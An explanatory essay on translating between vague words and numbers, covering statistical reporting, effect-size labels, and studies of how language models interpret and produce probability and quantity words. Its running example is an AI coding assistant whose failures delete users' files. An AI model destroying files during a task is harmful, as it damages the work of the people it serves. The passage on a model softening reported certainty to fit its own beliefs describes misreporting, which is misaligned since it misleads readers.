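Here $s_j$ is the adjective's distance from neutral on a scale, $c_i$ is the adverb's multiplier, and $x_{ij}$ is the rating of the two words together. $K$ corrects for rating scales whose zero isn't the neutral point. In a made-up example, "large" is 2 units above neutral and $K$ is zero. If "slightly" multiplies by 0.5 and "extremely" by 1.5, "slightly large" is rated 1 and "extremely large" is rated 3.

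Cliff tested the formula by having people rate combinations of 10 adverbs and 15 adjectives, such as "extremely lovable", from unfavourable to favourable. According to Hersh and Caramazza, the predictions were extremely accurate. The formula also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd. "Average" has a value near zero, so multiplying it has little effect.

Multiplication doesn't work for probabilities, because they can't exceed 100%. If "likely" means 70%, multiplying it by 1.5 gives an impossible 105%. Mosteller and Youtz's halving rule avoids this problem.

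Cliff measured how favourable words sound, so the manager can't use his multipliers to work out how many failures "slightly lower" stands for. A multiplier is useful only to someone who already has a value for the word it multiplies. Hersh and Caramazza prefer membership functions to single values for size words too. In their experiments, people judged whether phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large" applied to squares of different sizes, and membership functions could describe the answers of the group as a whole.

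The adverb may have no effect when a reader sees only one version of a sentence. Nouwen, in *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification*, cites three studies from the 1990s in which different participants saw different wordings, and intensifiers such as "very" seemed to add nothing to the meaning. One theory that Nouwen discusses would explain this result. On this theory, intensifiers have no content of their own, and listeners infer a stronger meaning because the speaker bothered to add a word. A reader who never sees the plain version may not notice the extra word. If "slightly" works the same way, the manager could read "slightly lower" as just "lower".

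### Three calculations from the same two counts

The coding assistant's results can be described in three different ways. The *relative change* is the drop divided by the starting level, $(10-5)/10$, or 50%. The *absolute change* is the difference between the two failure rates, $1.67\%-0.83\%$, or about 0.83 percentage points. A significance test measures how easily chance could have produced a gap this big.

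For two rates, the usual test divides the gap by its *standard error*, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance from one test to another:

$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}=\frac{0.00833}{0.00641}\approx 1.3$$

The two observed rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the numbers of runs are $n_1$ and $n_2$, and $p$ is the failure rate across all the runs, 15 in 1,200. A $z$ of 1.3 gives a *p-value* of about 0.19, which means that if the two models had the same true failure rate, a gap at least this big, in either direction, would appear in about 19% of such tests. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

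| Calculation | Result | A sentence it supports | A sentence it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | 50% lower | "In this test, the new model failed half as often." | "The new model will halve the failures our customers see." |
| Absolute change | 0.83 points lower | "The new model had about one fewer failure per 120 runs." | "Failures fell by 0.83%." |
| Significance test | z ≈ 1.3, p ≈ 0.19 | "The test doesn't clearly show which model fails less." | "The two models are equally reliable." |

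"Halved" would be just as true if failures had fallen from 300 to 150, or from 2 to 1. A writer can also make the same change sound large by reporting failures or small by reporting successes, since the success rate rose from 98.3% to 99.2%, a relative increase of less than 1%.

The absolute change is more useful for planning. A company whose developers run the assistant 10,000 times a day would expect about 167 deletions a day at the old rate and 83 at the new one. A developer who runs it ten times a week would expect one deletion every twelve weeks instead of every six. But writers often misstate the absolute change by dropping the word "points". "Failures fell by 0.83%" literally means that they went from 1.67% of runs to 1.65%.

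The p-value is the easiest of the three to misuse. A p-value of 0.19 doesn't mean there is a 19% chance that the models are equally good, or an 81% chance that the new one is better. The formula is also rough with so few failures. A simpler check is to imagine tossing a coin to assign each of the 15 failures to a model. A split of 10 to 5, or a more uneven one, comes up 30% of the time, so the evidence is even weaker than 0.19 suggests.

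A 95% confidence interval for the absolute change runs from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.4 points, so the new model may almost never fail, or it may fail somewhat more often than the old one. It is fair to call this "no clear difference" but wrong to call it "no difference". The best short summary includes both counts and a note that a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

### "Significant" and "important"

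In everyday English "significant" means important, but in statistics it means hard to explain by chance. Readers often can't tell which sense the writer intended. In *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count an unexplained "significant" as vague language, along with "many" and "better". They treat exaggerating the importance of a difference that is statistically detectable but too small to matter as a separate error.

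The number of runs affects the statistical significance of a difference but not its importance. If the company had tested each model 6,000 times and counted 100 failures for the old model and 50 for the new one, the failure rates would be the same as before, but $z$ would be about 4.1, which is very strong evidence of a difference. The new model would still delete a file half as often. About 1,370 runs per model would have been enough for the same rates to reach the usual significance threshold.

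With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose two models each complete two million runs, and one fails in 1.00% of them and the other in 0.98%. The difference is statistically significant ($z$ is about 2.0), but it amounts to one fewer failure in 5,000 runs, and few managers would change anything because of it.

The opposite mistake is probably more dangerous in safety testing. A writer who sees p = 0.19 and reports "no significant increase in failures" may reassure a reader about a rise that the test was too small to detect. If the models in the example had swapped results, so that the new one failed 10 times and the old one 5, the p-value would have been the same, but it would not have been evidence that the new model is safe. The writer has to argue separately for whether a difference is important, based on how much harm a deletion does and how many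 runs there will be.

### Small, medium and large effects

Researchers who compare scores on an unfamiliar scale often use *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

$$d=\frac{M_1-M_2}{s}$$

Suppose one version of the assistant takes 40 minutes per task on average and another takes 36. If times have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, $d$ is 0.2. If the standard deviation is 5 minutes, the same four-minute saving gives a $d$ of 0.8. This is because $d$ measures a difference relative to the ordinary variation between cases.

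The psychologist Jacob Cohen labeled three values of $d$ in his textbook *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* and illustrated them with the heights of girls of different ages. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen member of the higher group scores above a randomly chosen member of the lower one, assuming bell-shaped distributions of equal width.

| d | Cohen's label | His illustration | Chance that the higher group's member scores higher |
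|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | Girls aged 15 and 16 | 56% |
| 0.5 | Medium | Girls aged 14 and 18 | 64% |
| 0.8 | Large | Girls aged 13 and 18 | 71% |

Cohen meant the labels mainly for planning studies. A researcher has to guess the size of an effect to work out how many participants to recruit, and Cohen offered the three values for researchers with no better basis for a guess. He warned that the meanings of "small", "medium" and "large" depend on the field and the research method, and that fixed definitions were risky across a subject as varied as behavioural science. Many researchers nevertheless use the labels to describe finished results.

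The running example shows how badly this can go. Cohen had a similar measure for the difference between two rates, called $h$, with the same three benchmarks:

$$h=2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1}-2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

For the coding assistant, $h$ is about 0.08, well below the benchmark for "small". If the new model had never failed by deleting files, $h$ would have been only 0.26. That would still be a small effect by these benchmarks, because the fault was already uncommon and left little room for change.

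One response is to choose better benchmarks. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), the psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer proposed new labels for the correlation $r$, which measures how closely two quantities go together. They called 0.1 small, 0.2 medium and 0.3 large, whereas Cohen had used 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They based this partly on comparisons with well-established findings. The correlation between taking an antihistamine and having fewer allergy symptoms, for example, is only about 0.11, yet many people find the pills worth taking. They also argued that an effect too small to matter once can become important when it is repeated thousands of times. That argument suits software well, since a reduction of 0.83 percentage points per run means 83 fewer deletions a day for the company with 10,000 daily runs.

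Other researchers have made benchmarks for a single field. In 2020, the education researcher Matthew Kraft suggested that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on standardised test scores should count as large when it comes from a randomised trial of a school programme. Cohen labels the same number "small". Both labels can be right, because Kraft compares the effect with what other school programmes achieve.

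Some statisticians would rather have no benchmarks. In *Meta-Analysis in Social Research* (1981), Glass, McGaw and Smith argued that it was unwise to attach adjectives to ranges of effect size. They held that an effect's value depends on its costs and benefits, so a cheap change with a tiny effect may be worth more than an expensive one with a bigger effect. Their position is stronger for the coding assistant, because everyone understands what a deleted file is and the writer can report how many there were. The case for benchmarks is better when the unit means nothing to the reader, as with a three-point gain on an unfamiliar questionnaire, but even then the writer should name the comparison class.

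### Size and certainty in one sentence

A medical review has to tell readers how big an effect is and how far to trust the estimate. GRADE, a system for rating the research behind medical findings, has standard sentences that do both. Nancy Santesso and colleagues published a set of them in 2020. The table gives a shortened version for a treatment that reduces something.

| Certainty of evidence | Large effect | Small but important effect | Trivial effect or none |
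|---|---|---|---|
| High | "results in a large reduction" | "reduces slightly" | "results in little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "likely results in a large reduction" | "likely reduces slightly" | "likely results in little to no difference" |
| Low | "may result in a large reduction" | "may reduce slightly" | "may result in little to no difference" |
| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain" | "the evidence is very uncertain" | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

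The writer chooses the column by the size of the effect and the row by the quality of the evidence. If several big, well-run trials show that a medicine shortens colds from 7 days to 6.5, and the reviewers consider half a day small but worth having, the writer would write "The medicine reduces the length of colds slightly." If another medicine cuts hospital admissions from 20 patients in 100 to 10, but the only evidence is two small trials with serious flaws, the writer would write "The medicine may result in a large reduction in hospital admissions." Readers can tell from the wording that the second effect is bigger but less certain.

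None of these sentences uses the word "significant". GRADE also has no universal number for "large". Reviewers set the thresholds for each outcome, because two fewer deaths per 100 patients matter much more than two fewer mild headaches.

Putting everything in one sentence keeps it compact, but readers may misunderstand the word "likely". In this table it expresses confidence in the evidence, but readers may take it for a probability, as in an IPCC report, even though nobody has calculated one.

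For the coding assistant, a writer might choose "The new model may reduce file deletions slightly", because only 15 failures across both models are weak evidence. This wording gives the direction of the results without the false confidence of "halved". "Slightly" is the writer's own judgement of how much 0.83 points matter, so the sentence should include the counts.

### The slopes of "climbing" and "plunging"

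Words for change over time also convey speed. A share price that "plunges" falls faster than one that "declines". Bendeck, Bromley and Setlur (2024) measured the difference in *SlopeSeeker* by asking people to match words to arrows. They wanted the data for a search tool that could find, for example, all the shares that "tanked" in a given year.

In the first experiment, researchers recruited 80 people through a mailing list at an analytics software company and showed them words one at a time from a list of 41. Seventeen of the words described falls, 14 described rises and 10 described flat lines. For each word, participants saw 13 arrows, ranging from straight up to straight down in steps of about 15 degrees, and clicked every arrow that fitted. The researchers used the 5,346 answers to draw a curve for each word showing which angles people chose most often.

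The peaks of the curves put the words in a sensible order, from "tanking" as the steepest fall to "booming" as the steepest rise, but the curves overlapped heavily. Each arrow received 21 different words on average, and none received fewer than 16. Some words also covered a wider range of angles than others. "Rising", for example, could describe most of the slopes that "climbing" could, as well as others. A reader who sees "climbing" therefore learns the direction but only roughly how steep the change is. A writer who switches from "climbing" to "rising" for variety may unintentionally suggest that the increase has slowed.

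A second experiment tested adverbs in much the way that Cliff had. Participants chose one arrow for a plain word such as "dropping", then chose arrows for the same word with four different adverbs. If someone put "dropping" at 48 degrees below horizontal and "sharply dropping" at 88, the multiplier for "sharply" was 88/48, or about 1.8. The most typical multipliers were:

| Adverb | Effect on the angle |
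|---|---|
| Slowly | ×0.4 |
| Gradually | ×0.6 |
| Quickly | ×1.3 |
| Sharply | ×1.5 |

The design partly guaranteed that the adverbs would have an effect. Participants couldn't give "sharply dropping" the same arrow as "dropping", and the researchers removed answers in which an adverb worked in the unexpected direction. Participants also saw the plain word first, so the experiment doesn't show whether "sharply" makes a difference to someone who hasn't just seen "dropping" without it. The sizes of the multipliers are still informative. An adverb can outweigh the verb, as when "slowly plunging" ranked as a gentler fall than "quickly declining" by typical angle. Some participants rejected "slowly plunging" as meaningless, but others gave it an angle.

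Agreement on words for shapes was no better. When 24 people labelled lines with a single bend, they gave one shape the labels "valley", "trough", "spike" and "crash", and they used "uptick" for 12 different shapes.

These angles depend on the chart's proportions as well as the data. In an example from Bendeck and colleagues, a line that crosses a square chart from corner to corner rises at 45 degrees, and their participants would call it "ascending". In a chart three times as wide as it is tall, the same data make an angle of about 18 degrees, and "growing" or "mounting" fits better. The researchers had to correct for the width of their charts before the software could label them.

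The vertical axis matters just as much. Suppose a square chart shows the coding assistant's failure rate falling in a straight line from 1.67% to 0.83%. The line slopes down at about 23 degrees if the axis runs from 0% to 2%, and at about 43 degrees if it runs from 0.8% to 1.7%. If the axis runs from 0% to 100%, the line looks flat. A person or language model describing the chart could therefore write that the same rate "plummeted" or "held steady". To avoid this, the writer has to choose the word based on the numbers and state the period over which they changed.

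### How a steady rise becomes a "surge"

Fu and colleagues collected 700 published claims and charts to classify how writing about data goes wrong. Their category of rhetorical overstatement includes calling a steady increase a "surge" or a routine fluctuation a "catastrophe". It also includes certainty that the data don't support, such as saying an event "will definitely occur" when the forecast has a wide margin of error. Despite its name, the category covers understatement too.

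The researchers treat a mismatch between a chart and its text as a separate problem, such as a caption that describes a "sharp spike" when the chart shows a gradual rise. A reader can catch that error by looking at the chart, but has nothing to check an unsupported "surge" against when the sentence gives no figures.

Fu and colleagues took 300 claims from fact-checking websites and found overstatement in 12.5% of them and wrong numbers in 35%. These figures don't show how common either problem is in ordinary writing, because the sample contained only claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true. Fact-checkers probably also prefer claims they can disprove, and a wrong number is easier to disprove than an exaggerated verb. One researcher did most of the coding, with colleagues checking examples, so the distinction between a "steady increase" and a surge was largely one person's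 judgement.

The taxonomy also includes *scope dilution*, which can make a change look small without a misleading adjective. The writer compares the change with something so large that almost anything would look tiny beside it. Fu and colleagues say that earlier research hadn't explicitly described this technique. Their examples include comparing the ice lost from a glacier with the glacier's total volume, and deaths from COVID-19 with the whole population. The numbers in such a comparison can all be correct. Someone who wanted to play down the old coding assistant's 10 failures could similarly compare the deleted files with every file on the test machines, perhaps several million, and truthfully call the loss "negligible".

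## How language models translate between words and numbers

A language model that summarises the coding assistant's results has to turn numbers into words like "rare", "unlikely" and "slightly lower". Most experiments instead test the reader's task, by giving a model a word and asking what number it stands for. This is easier to score, because researchers can compare the model's answers with decades of surveys that asked people the same question.

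In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues compared how 19 models and people interpret 11 expressions of probability, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small ones that anyone can download, such as Llama 3 8B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model rated every expression ten times, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. The prompt stated that a higher number means more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. The human answers were the averages that Mosteller and Youtz pooled from 20 studies.

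On average, the models put the words in the same order as people, and the two groups agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. Models disagreed with one another about "possible" more than about any other word, and people were split over it too. Taken literally, "possible" doesn't imply a particular number, and 50 is an obvious default for a model.

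Apart from the three fixed points, models tended to give both positive and negative words higher numbers than people did. The evidence that this upward bias is stronger for negative words is weak, although Petridis and colleagues' abstract mentions the bias only for negative expressions such as "unlikely" and "improbable". The bias was about 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive ones on average (p = 0.05), but the median difference was 0.9 points, and a second test gave p = 0.067. When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference was no longer significant. Later in the paper, the researchers call it "suggestive rather than established".

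### Higher than which people?

Petridis and colleagues also checked whether models' numbers for opposite words add up to less than 100, as people's do.

| Pair | Total for people | Total for models |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 |
| Very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 |
| Improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 |
| Unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 |

The models' totals are closer to 100 than those from these older studies. But "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 95 in Kucharski's 2026 quiz, almost the same as for the models. A model that reads "unlikely" as 20% would probably be above the pooled average from before 1990 and exactly at the quiz's median. For "probable" and "improbable", the quiz total was 85, close to the older figure, so a newer benchmark wouldn't remove the whole difference. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's use of these words may have changed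 since the older studies.

If the upward shift is real, a model may use "unlikely" for a higher probability than readers take it to mean. Suppose a model uses the word for a 22% chance of failure and a manager takes it to mean 16%. Over 600 runs, she would expect 96 failures instead of the 132 that the model's figure implies. Readers would be too optimistic about bad events ("side effects are unlikely") and too pessimistic about good ones ("recovery is unlikely"). They would also underestimate the model's figure when it uses "likely", though perhaps by less.

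This conclusion assumes that a model uses words the same way when it writes as when it reads. A model could read "unlikely" as 22% but write it only for events with a probability below 10%.

### The round trip

To check whether the two directions agree, Petridis and colleagues used a round trip. They gave each model a random number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. If a model turns 43 into "about even" and "about even" into 50, the error is 7 points. A model's score is its average error over all trials:

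$$\text{round-trip error}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|x_i-\hat{x}_i\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the number the model started with, $\hat{x}_i$ is the number it got back, and $N$ is 150 because each of 30 random numbers was repeated five times.

A simple baseline for the score is a model that ignores its input and always answers 50. It would be off by 0 to 50 points, or 25 on average. Any useful translation should have a lower average error.

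At the other extreme, even a perfectly consistent model can't reach zero error if it uses only a few phrases. If it returns only $k$ evenly spaced numbers, each covers a band $100/k$ points wide. A random number is on average a quarter of a band's width from the middle of its band, so the smallest possible average error is $25/k$ points. For seven labels, that is about 3.6 points. The always-50 model is the case where $k$ is 1.

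| Model | Different numbers it came back with | Smallest possible error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

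Most of the 19 models did far better than a baseline that always answers 50, and the best came within a few points of the smallest error their vocabulary allowed. Four small models scored worse than 25, the baseline's expected error. With 30 random numbers, the baseline's actual error could easily have been two or three points higher or lower, so these four models did about as badly as the baseline.

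A model can have a high error without answering at random. The researchers shuffled each model's results 5,000 times to see how often chance pairings would do as well. GPT-5.4 nano's score was clearly better than chance, while Mistral 7B's was not. GPT-5.4 nano also chose its phrases fairly consistently, so its errors seem to come mostly from turning phrases back into numbers. Gemma 4 8B had the opposite weakness, producing about three different phrases on average when given the same number five times.

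Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same developer. GPT-5 had an error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5. Developers have since released stronger models, and this pattern gives some reason to expect low round-trip errors from them too.

A low error shows that a model converts between words and numbers consistently, but readers may still interpret the words differently. A model that wrote "unlikely" for 40% and read it back as 40% would have no error, yet most people would take the word to mean about 20%. The score also reveals little about rare events, because it measures error in percentage points. If a model turns a 1% failure rate into "very unlikely" and reads that back as 5%, the error is only 4 points, but for the coding assistant that is the difference between 6 and 30 failures in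 600 runs.

### Asking for an explanation

Petridis and colleagues repeated the word-to-number test and asked the models for a short explanation. This usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it made the models differ more from one another and didn't remove the upward shift.

For a few models it created new errors. In one trial, GPT-5.4 nano gave "impossible" a probability of 90%. gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% after working out how likely somebody was to type the exact text of the prompt. Its explanation made it clear that it had answered the wrong question, whereas a bare "1" would have looked like a bizarre reading of the phrase.

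Some of the stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, became much less consistent about "possible" when they had to explain it, though their answers for most other words hardly varied. They may have used different senses of the word in different trials. With only ten answers per model, the researchers couldn't tell whether the answers fell into two groups, as people's answers do.

### "Likely" at 65% or 80%

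A University of Southern California (USC) study has had more public attention than the one by Petridis and colleagues, and its results sound worse. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put 17 expressions into short scenarios, asked models for probabilities, and compared the answers with those of the 123 people in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. The study later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. In a USC news article, *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, Ballon puts the number at 13 of 17.

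The number of significant differences doesn't show how large they were. GPT-4's median differed from people's by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely", but was identical for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The largest differences were therefore on moderate words, which are very common in forecasts. GPT-3.5, the less capable model, was often closer to people than GPT-4 was.

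Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for an 80% chance while a reader assumes about 65%. He suggests that models may average over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, whereas people rely more on context and experience. But the 15-point gap comes from asking GPT-4 to interpret "likely", so it doesn't show which forecasts GPT-4 would call "likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, put GPT-4o's "very likely" at only 36%, but they based this on how often the model's own answers were correct, so the figure concerns its confidence in those answers.

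In the USC study, the GPT models' answers also varied with the language of the prompt. Each model's median for "highly likely" differed by 10 points between English and Chinese. For "we doubt", the difference was 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. Translation may explain much of this larger difference, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that something is likely rather than unlikely.

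In the 2024 version of the study, male and female subjects produced almost the same estimates, and answers varied less when the subject was gendered. Ballon likewise attributes the lower variation to the presence of a gendered pronoun, whether "he" or "she". The difference between the two was therefore smaller than Kejriwal suggests in writing that the estimates often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she".

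All the models in this study are now old. In a newer comparison, Petridis and colleagues also found that models assigned somewhat higher probabilities than people did to "likely" and "probable", so the direction of the gap has been more consistent than its size.

### When the model already has an opinion

In a real summary, "likely" describes a particular claim, and a model may already have information about whether that claim is true. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether that information affects how a model interprets such words. It uses sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asks what probability Sonia has in mind, regardless of whether it will actually rain.

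The first statements were ones that nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss had two pets. Eight of the ten models interpreted the 14 expressions much as people did. The researchers compared each model's average answer for an expression with the average answer of 94 people. The gap was 4.1 points for Gemini and 4.6 for GPT-4, compared with 8.9 for a typical individual and about 25 for random answers, so these two models were closer to the average person than most people are. Their answers also varied much less than people's did, so they did not reflect the range of readers' interpretations.

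Belem and colleagues then used statements about known facts, such as which city is the capital of Peru. A speaker's "likely" should get the same number whether or not the speaker is right. But the six best models gave numbers that were 7.0 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference. When the researchers tested 400 more statements, nine of the ten models again gave significantly lower numbers for false ones.

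One of their examples is much closer to summarising. In June 2024, they asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". When the claim was that human activity is the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" it. When the claim was that early vaccination is linked to autism, it wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link. The second headline may well be better for public health, but it no longer reports how sure the scientists in the passage were. A model that does this could also soften an accurate test result because the result looked implausible.

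This is only one pair of headlines from an old model. The newer tests by Petridis and colleagues can't show whether models still do this, because they tested words alone, with no statement to agree or disagree with.

### Medical questions and lotteries

Context can also change a model's interpretation when no fact is in dispute. For *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker sent four chatbots questions in March 2025 that a patient might ask about ten risk words. The chatbots often answered ordinary questions without giving a number. GPT-4o gave none 93.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 30.9%. The chatbots were even less likely to give a number when the condition was severe or the patient sounded anxious.

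In a second experiment, the researchers told the chatbots to answer with a number. The table shows the chatbots' answers to calm questions about mild conditions, alongside averages from a review of studies with people.

| Word | People | Four chatbots, average | Lowest and highest chatbot | EU definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6–6.0% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Uncommon | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5–15.0% | 0.1–1% |
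| Common | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5–65.5% | 1–10% |
| Unlikely | 17.7% | 19.2% | 18.0–20.5% | – |
| Possible | 43.3% | 30.0% | 13.8–55.5% | – |
| Likely | 71.9% | 69.1% | 66.8–74.2% | – |

The general upward shift doesn't appear here. The chatbots' numbers were close to people's for "likely" and "unlikely", and well below them for "possible" and "common". The two results don't contradict each other, because these models were older than most of those Petridis and colleagues tested and the questions were about illness. But they make it unsafe to assume that models always give words higher numbers than people do, or to correct their numbers by subtracting a few points.

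The chatbots' answers were also far from the official meanings. A patient who asks a chatbot what "rare" means on a medicine leaflet could get a number about 40 times the EU's upper limit. A patient who asks about a "common" side effect could hear that it affects 16.5% or 65.5% of people, depending on the chatbot. Anxious wording or a more severe condition significantly changed the number in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word.

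How a model defines "likely" may also differ from how it acts on the word. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) inferred the numerical values of 14 expressions from a model's choices between two lotteries. Both offered the same prize, but one stated the probability as a number and the other described it only in words. The researchers varied the number to find the point at which the model would choose each lottery half the time, and took that probability as the expression's value. For example, if a model picks the numerical lottery in 40% of trials at a 60% chance and in 80% of trials at a 70% chance, the expression's value is about 62.5%.

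The seven models, including GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, broadly agreed on the order of the words but gave them different values. Those values may reflect a tendency to avoid vague options as well as the words' meanings. A model with that tendency would choose the numerical lottery more often, which would make every word look weaker than the model would rate it if asked directly.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers in a standard set of lottery choices with words that matched them on each model's own scale. The models' choices should have stayed the same if the words and numbers meant the same to them, but the choices changed, and so did the measures of how strongly the models avoided losses. The matches were approximate, which may explain some of the change. Even so, a system in which one model writes "likely" and another acts on it may behave differently from one in which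 the first model writes "70%".

### "Most" and "many"

Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested how people and models choose a word for an amount, as a verbal summary requires. They tested 240 people and five models in six languages, using pictures of black squares and white circles. For each picture, participants chose "a few", "some", "many" or "most" to describe the squares and estimated what share of the shapes were squares. The estimate helps to distinguish a model that misjudges the picture from one that judges it correctly but picks an odd word.

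People used "most" most frequently for pictures they judged to be 91–100% squares. Two reasoning models, trained to work through problems step by step, used it most frequently at 51–70%. The models also used "many" for smaller shares, with half of their uses falling between 30% and 50%, compared with 40% to 80% for people. People may have used "most" for such high shares because they had no stronger option, such as "nearly all", but the models had the same four options.

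If one of these models described a 55% success rate as "most runs succeeded", the sentence would be true, but a reader might imagine a rate much closer to 100%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, sometimes used "most" incorrectly, to describe less than half of the shapes by its own estimates. The middle half of its estimates for "most" ranged from 40% to 70%.

The two reasoning models kept the words roughly in order, although one rarely used "many". The general-purpose models usually didn't keep them in order, even though models reliably order probability words presented as text. Misjudging the pictures can't fully explain this, because the researchers compared each word with the share the model itself had reported.

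### "Slightly" as an instruction

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) tested how one small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turned vague words for the size of a change into numbers, the reverse of summarising. The model received a request for architects to spend, for example, "slightly" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had to set the share of their time as a number. Tabach tried ten words in 6,620 runs.

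When the model wasn't given the current share, the ten words produced only five different median amounts. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, although a manager might choose between them with some care. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because it sounded like a request for restraint. The five strongest words gave between 60% and 70%, so the order was mostly right.

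This part of the experiment put weak words such as "slightly" at a disadvantage. Without a starting value, the model couldn't work out what a slight increase would be, and 50% may have been its default. Tabach didn't include an instruction with no adverb, which would have shown whether "slightly" had any effect.

In the other runs, the prompt stated the current share. Across these runs, the starting share explained about ten times as much of the variation in the final share as the word did. This is partly arithmetic, because any increase from 75% has to end above 75%. The starting share explained more overall, but when it was 25% or less, the word explained about five times as much as the starting share did. From 32% to 75%, the starting share explained about fourteen times as much as the word.

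At a starting share of 75%, the median result was 80% for every word, from "slightly" to "drastically". The 100% limit doesn't explain this, because the share could still have risen by 25 points. At a starting share of 89%, the results varied by word again, but stronger words didn't always produce larger increases. The weaker words produced small increases, while "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" produced no change in any of their 30 runs, usually with an explanation that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to a change in only one of 30 runs, while "drastically" did so in 28, with a median result of about 91%.

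People might also treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same instruction, but Tabach had no human answers to compare with the model's. The experiment also cannot show which words the model would choose to describe a fall in failures from 10 to 5.

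## Where models' written summaries depart from the numbers

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues had nine models choose labels for simulated predictions. In each trial, the model received 100 estimates of the chance of one event, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. It then picked one of the IPCC's seven labels for how likely the event was, and one of seven labels for how uncertain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

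The researchers generated the estimates themselves, so they knew how the predictions should rank. They set the most likely value at ten levels from 5% to 95% and the amount of uncertainty at ten levels, which gave 100 predictions. Each prediction appeared in six settings: floods, cancer, severe drug reactions, gambling, restaurant recommendations and sightings of the northern lights. They repeated each combination ten times at each of ten temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), for a total of 60,000 prompts per model.

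The *consistency* score in the table measures how often a model gave the same label to identical prompts. The *calibration* score measures whether it gave stronger labels to larger numbers, and is lower if it left labels unused. Both run from 0 to 1. A model that picked at random from all seven labels would have a calibration score of about 0.5, and one that gave every prediction the same label would score 0.

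| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
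| Gemma 3 4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, did very well on likelihood. It gave each of the ten likelihood levels one label, which it used in almost every setting. DeepSeek R1 7B was nearly as consistent but had the lowest likelihood score, probably because it used very few labels.

A model could choose words that are all slightly too strong and still put them in the right order, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also compared the labels with published numerical ranges. On average, the true value was 8 points from the middle of the range for GPT-5.4's label, and 24 to 41 points away for seven of the other models. A model that answered "about as likely as not" every time would have been off by 25 points.

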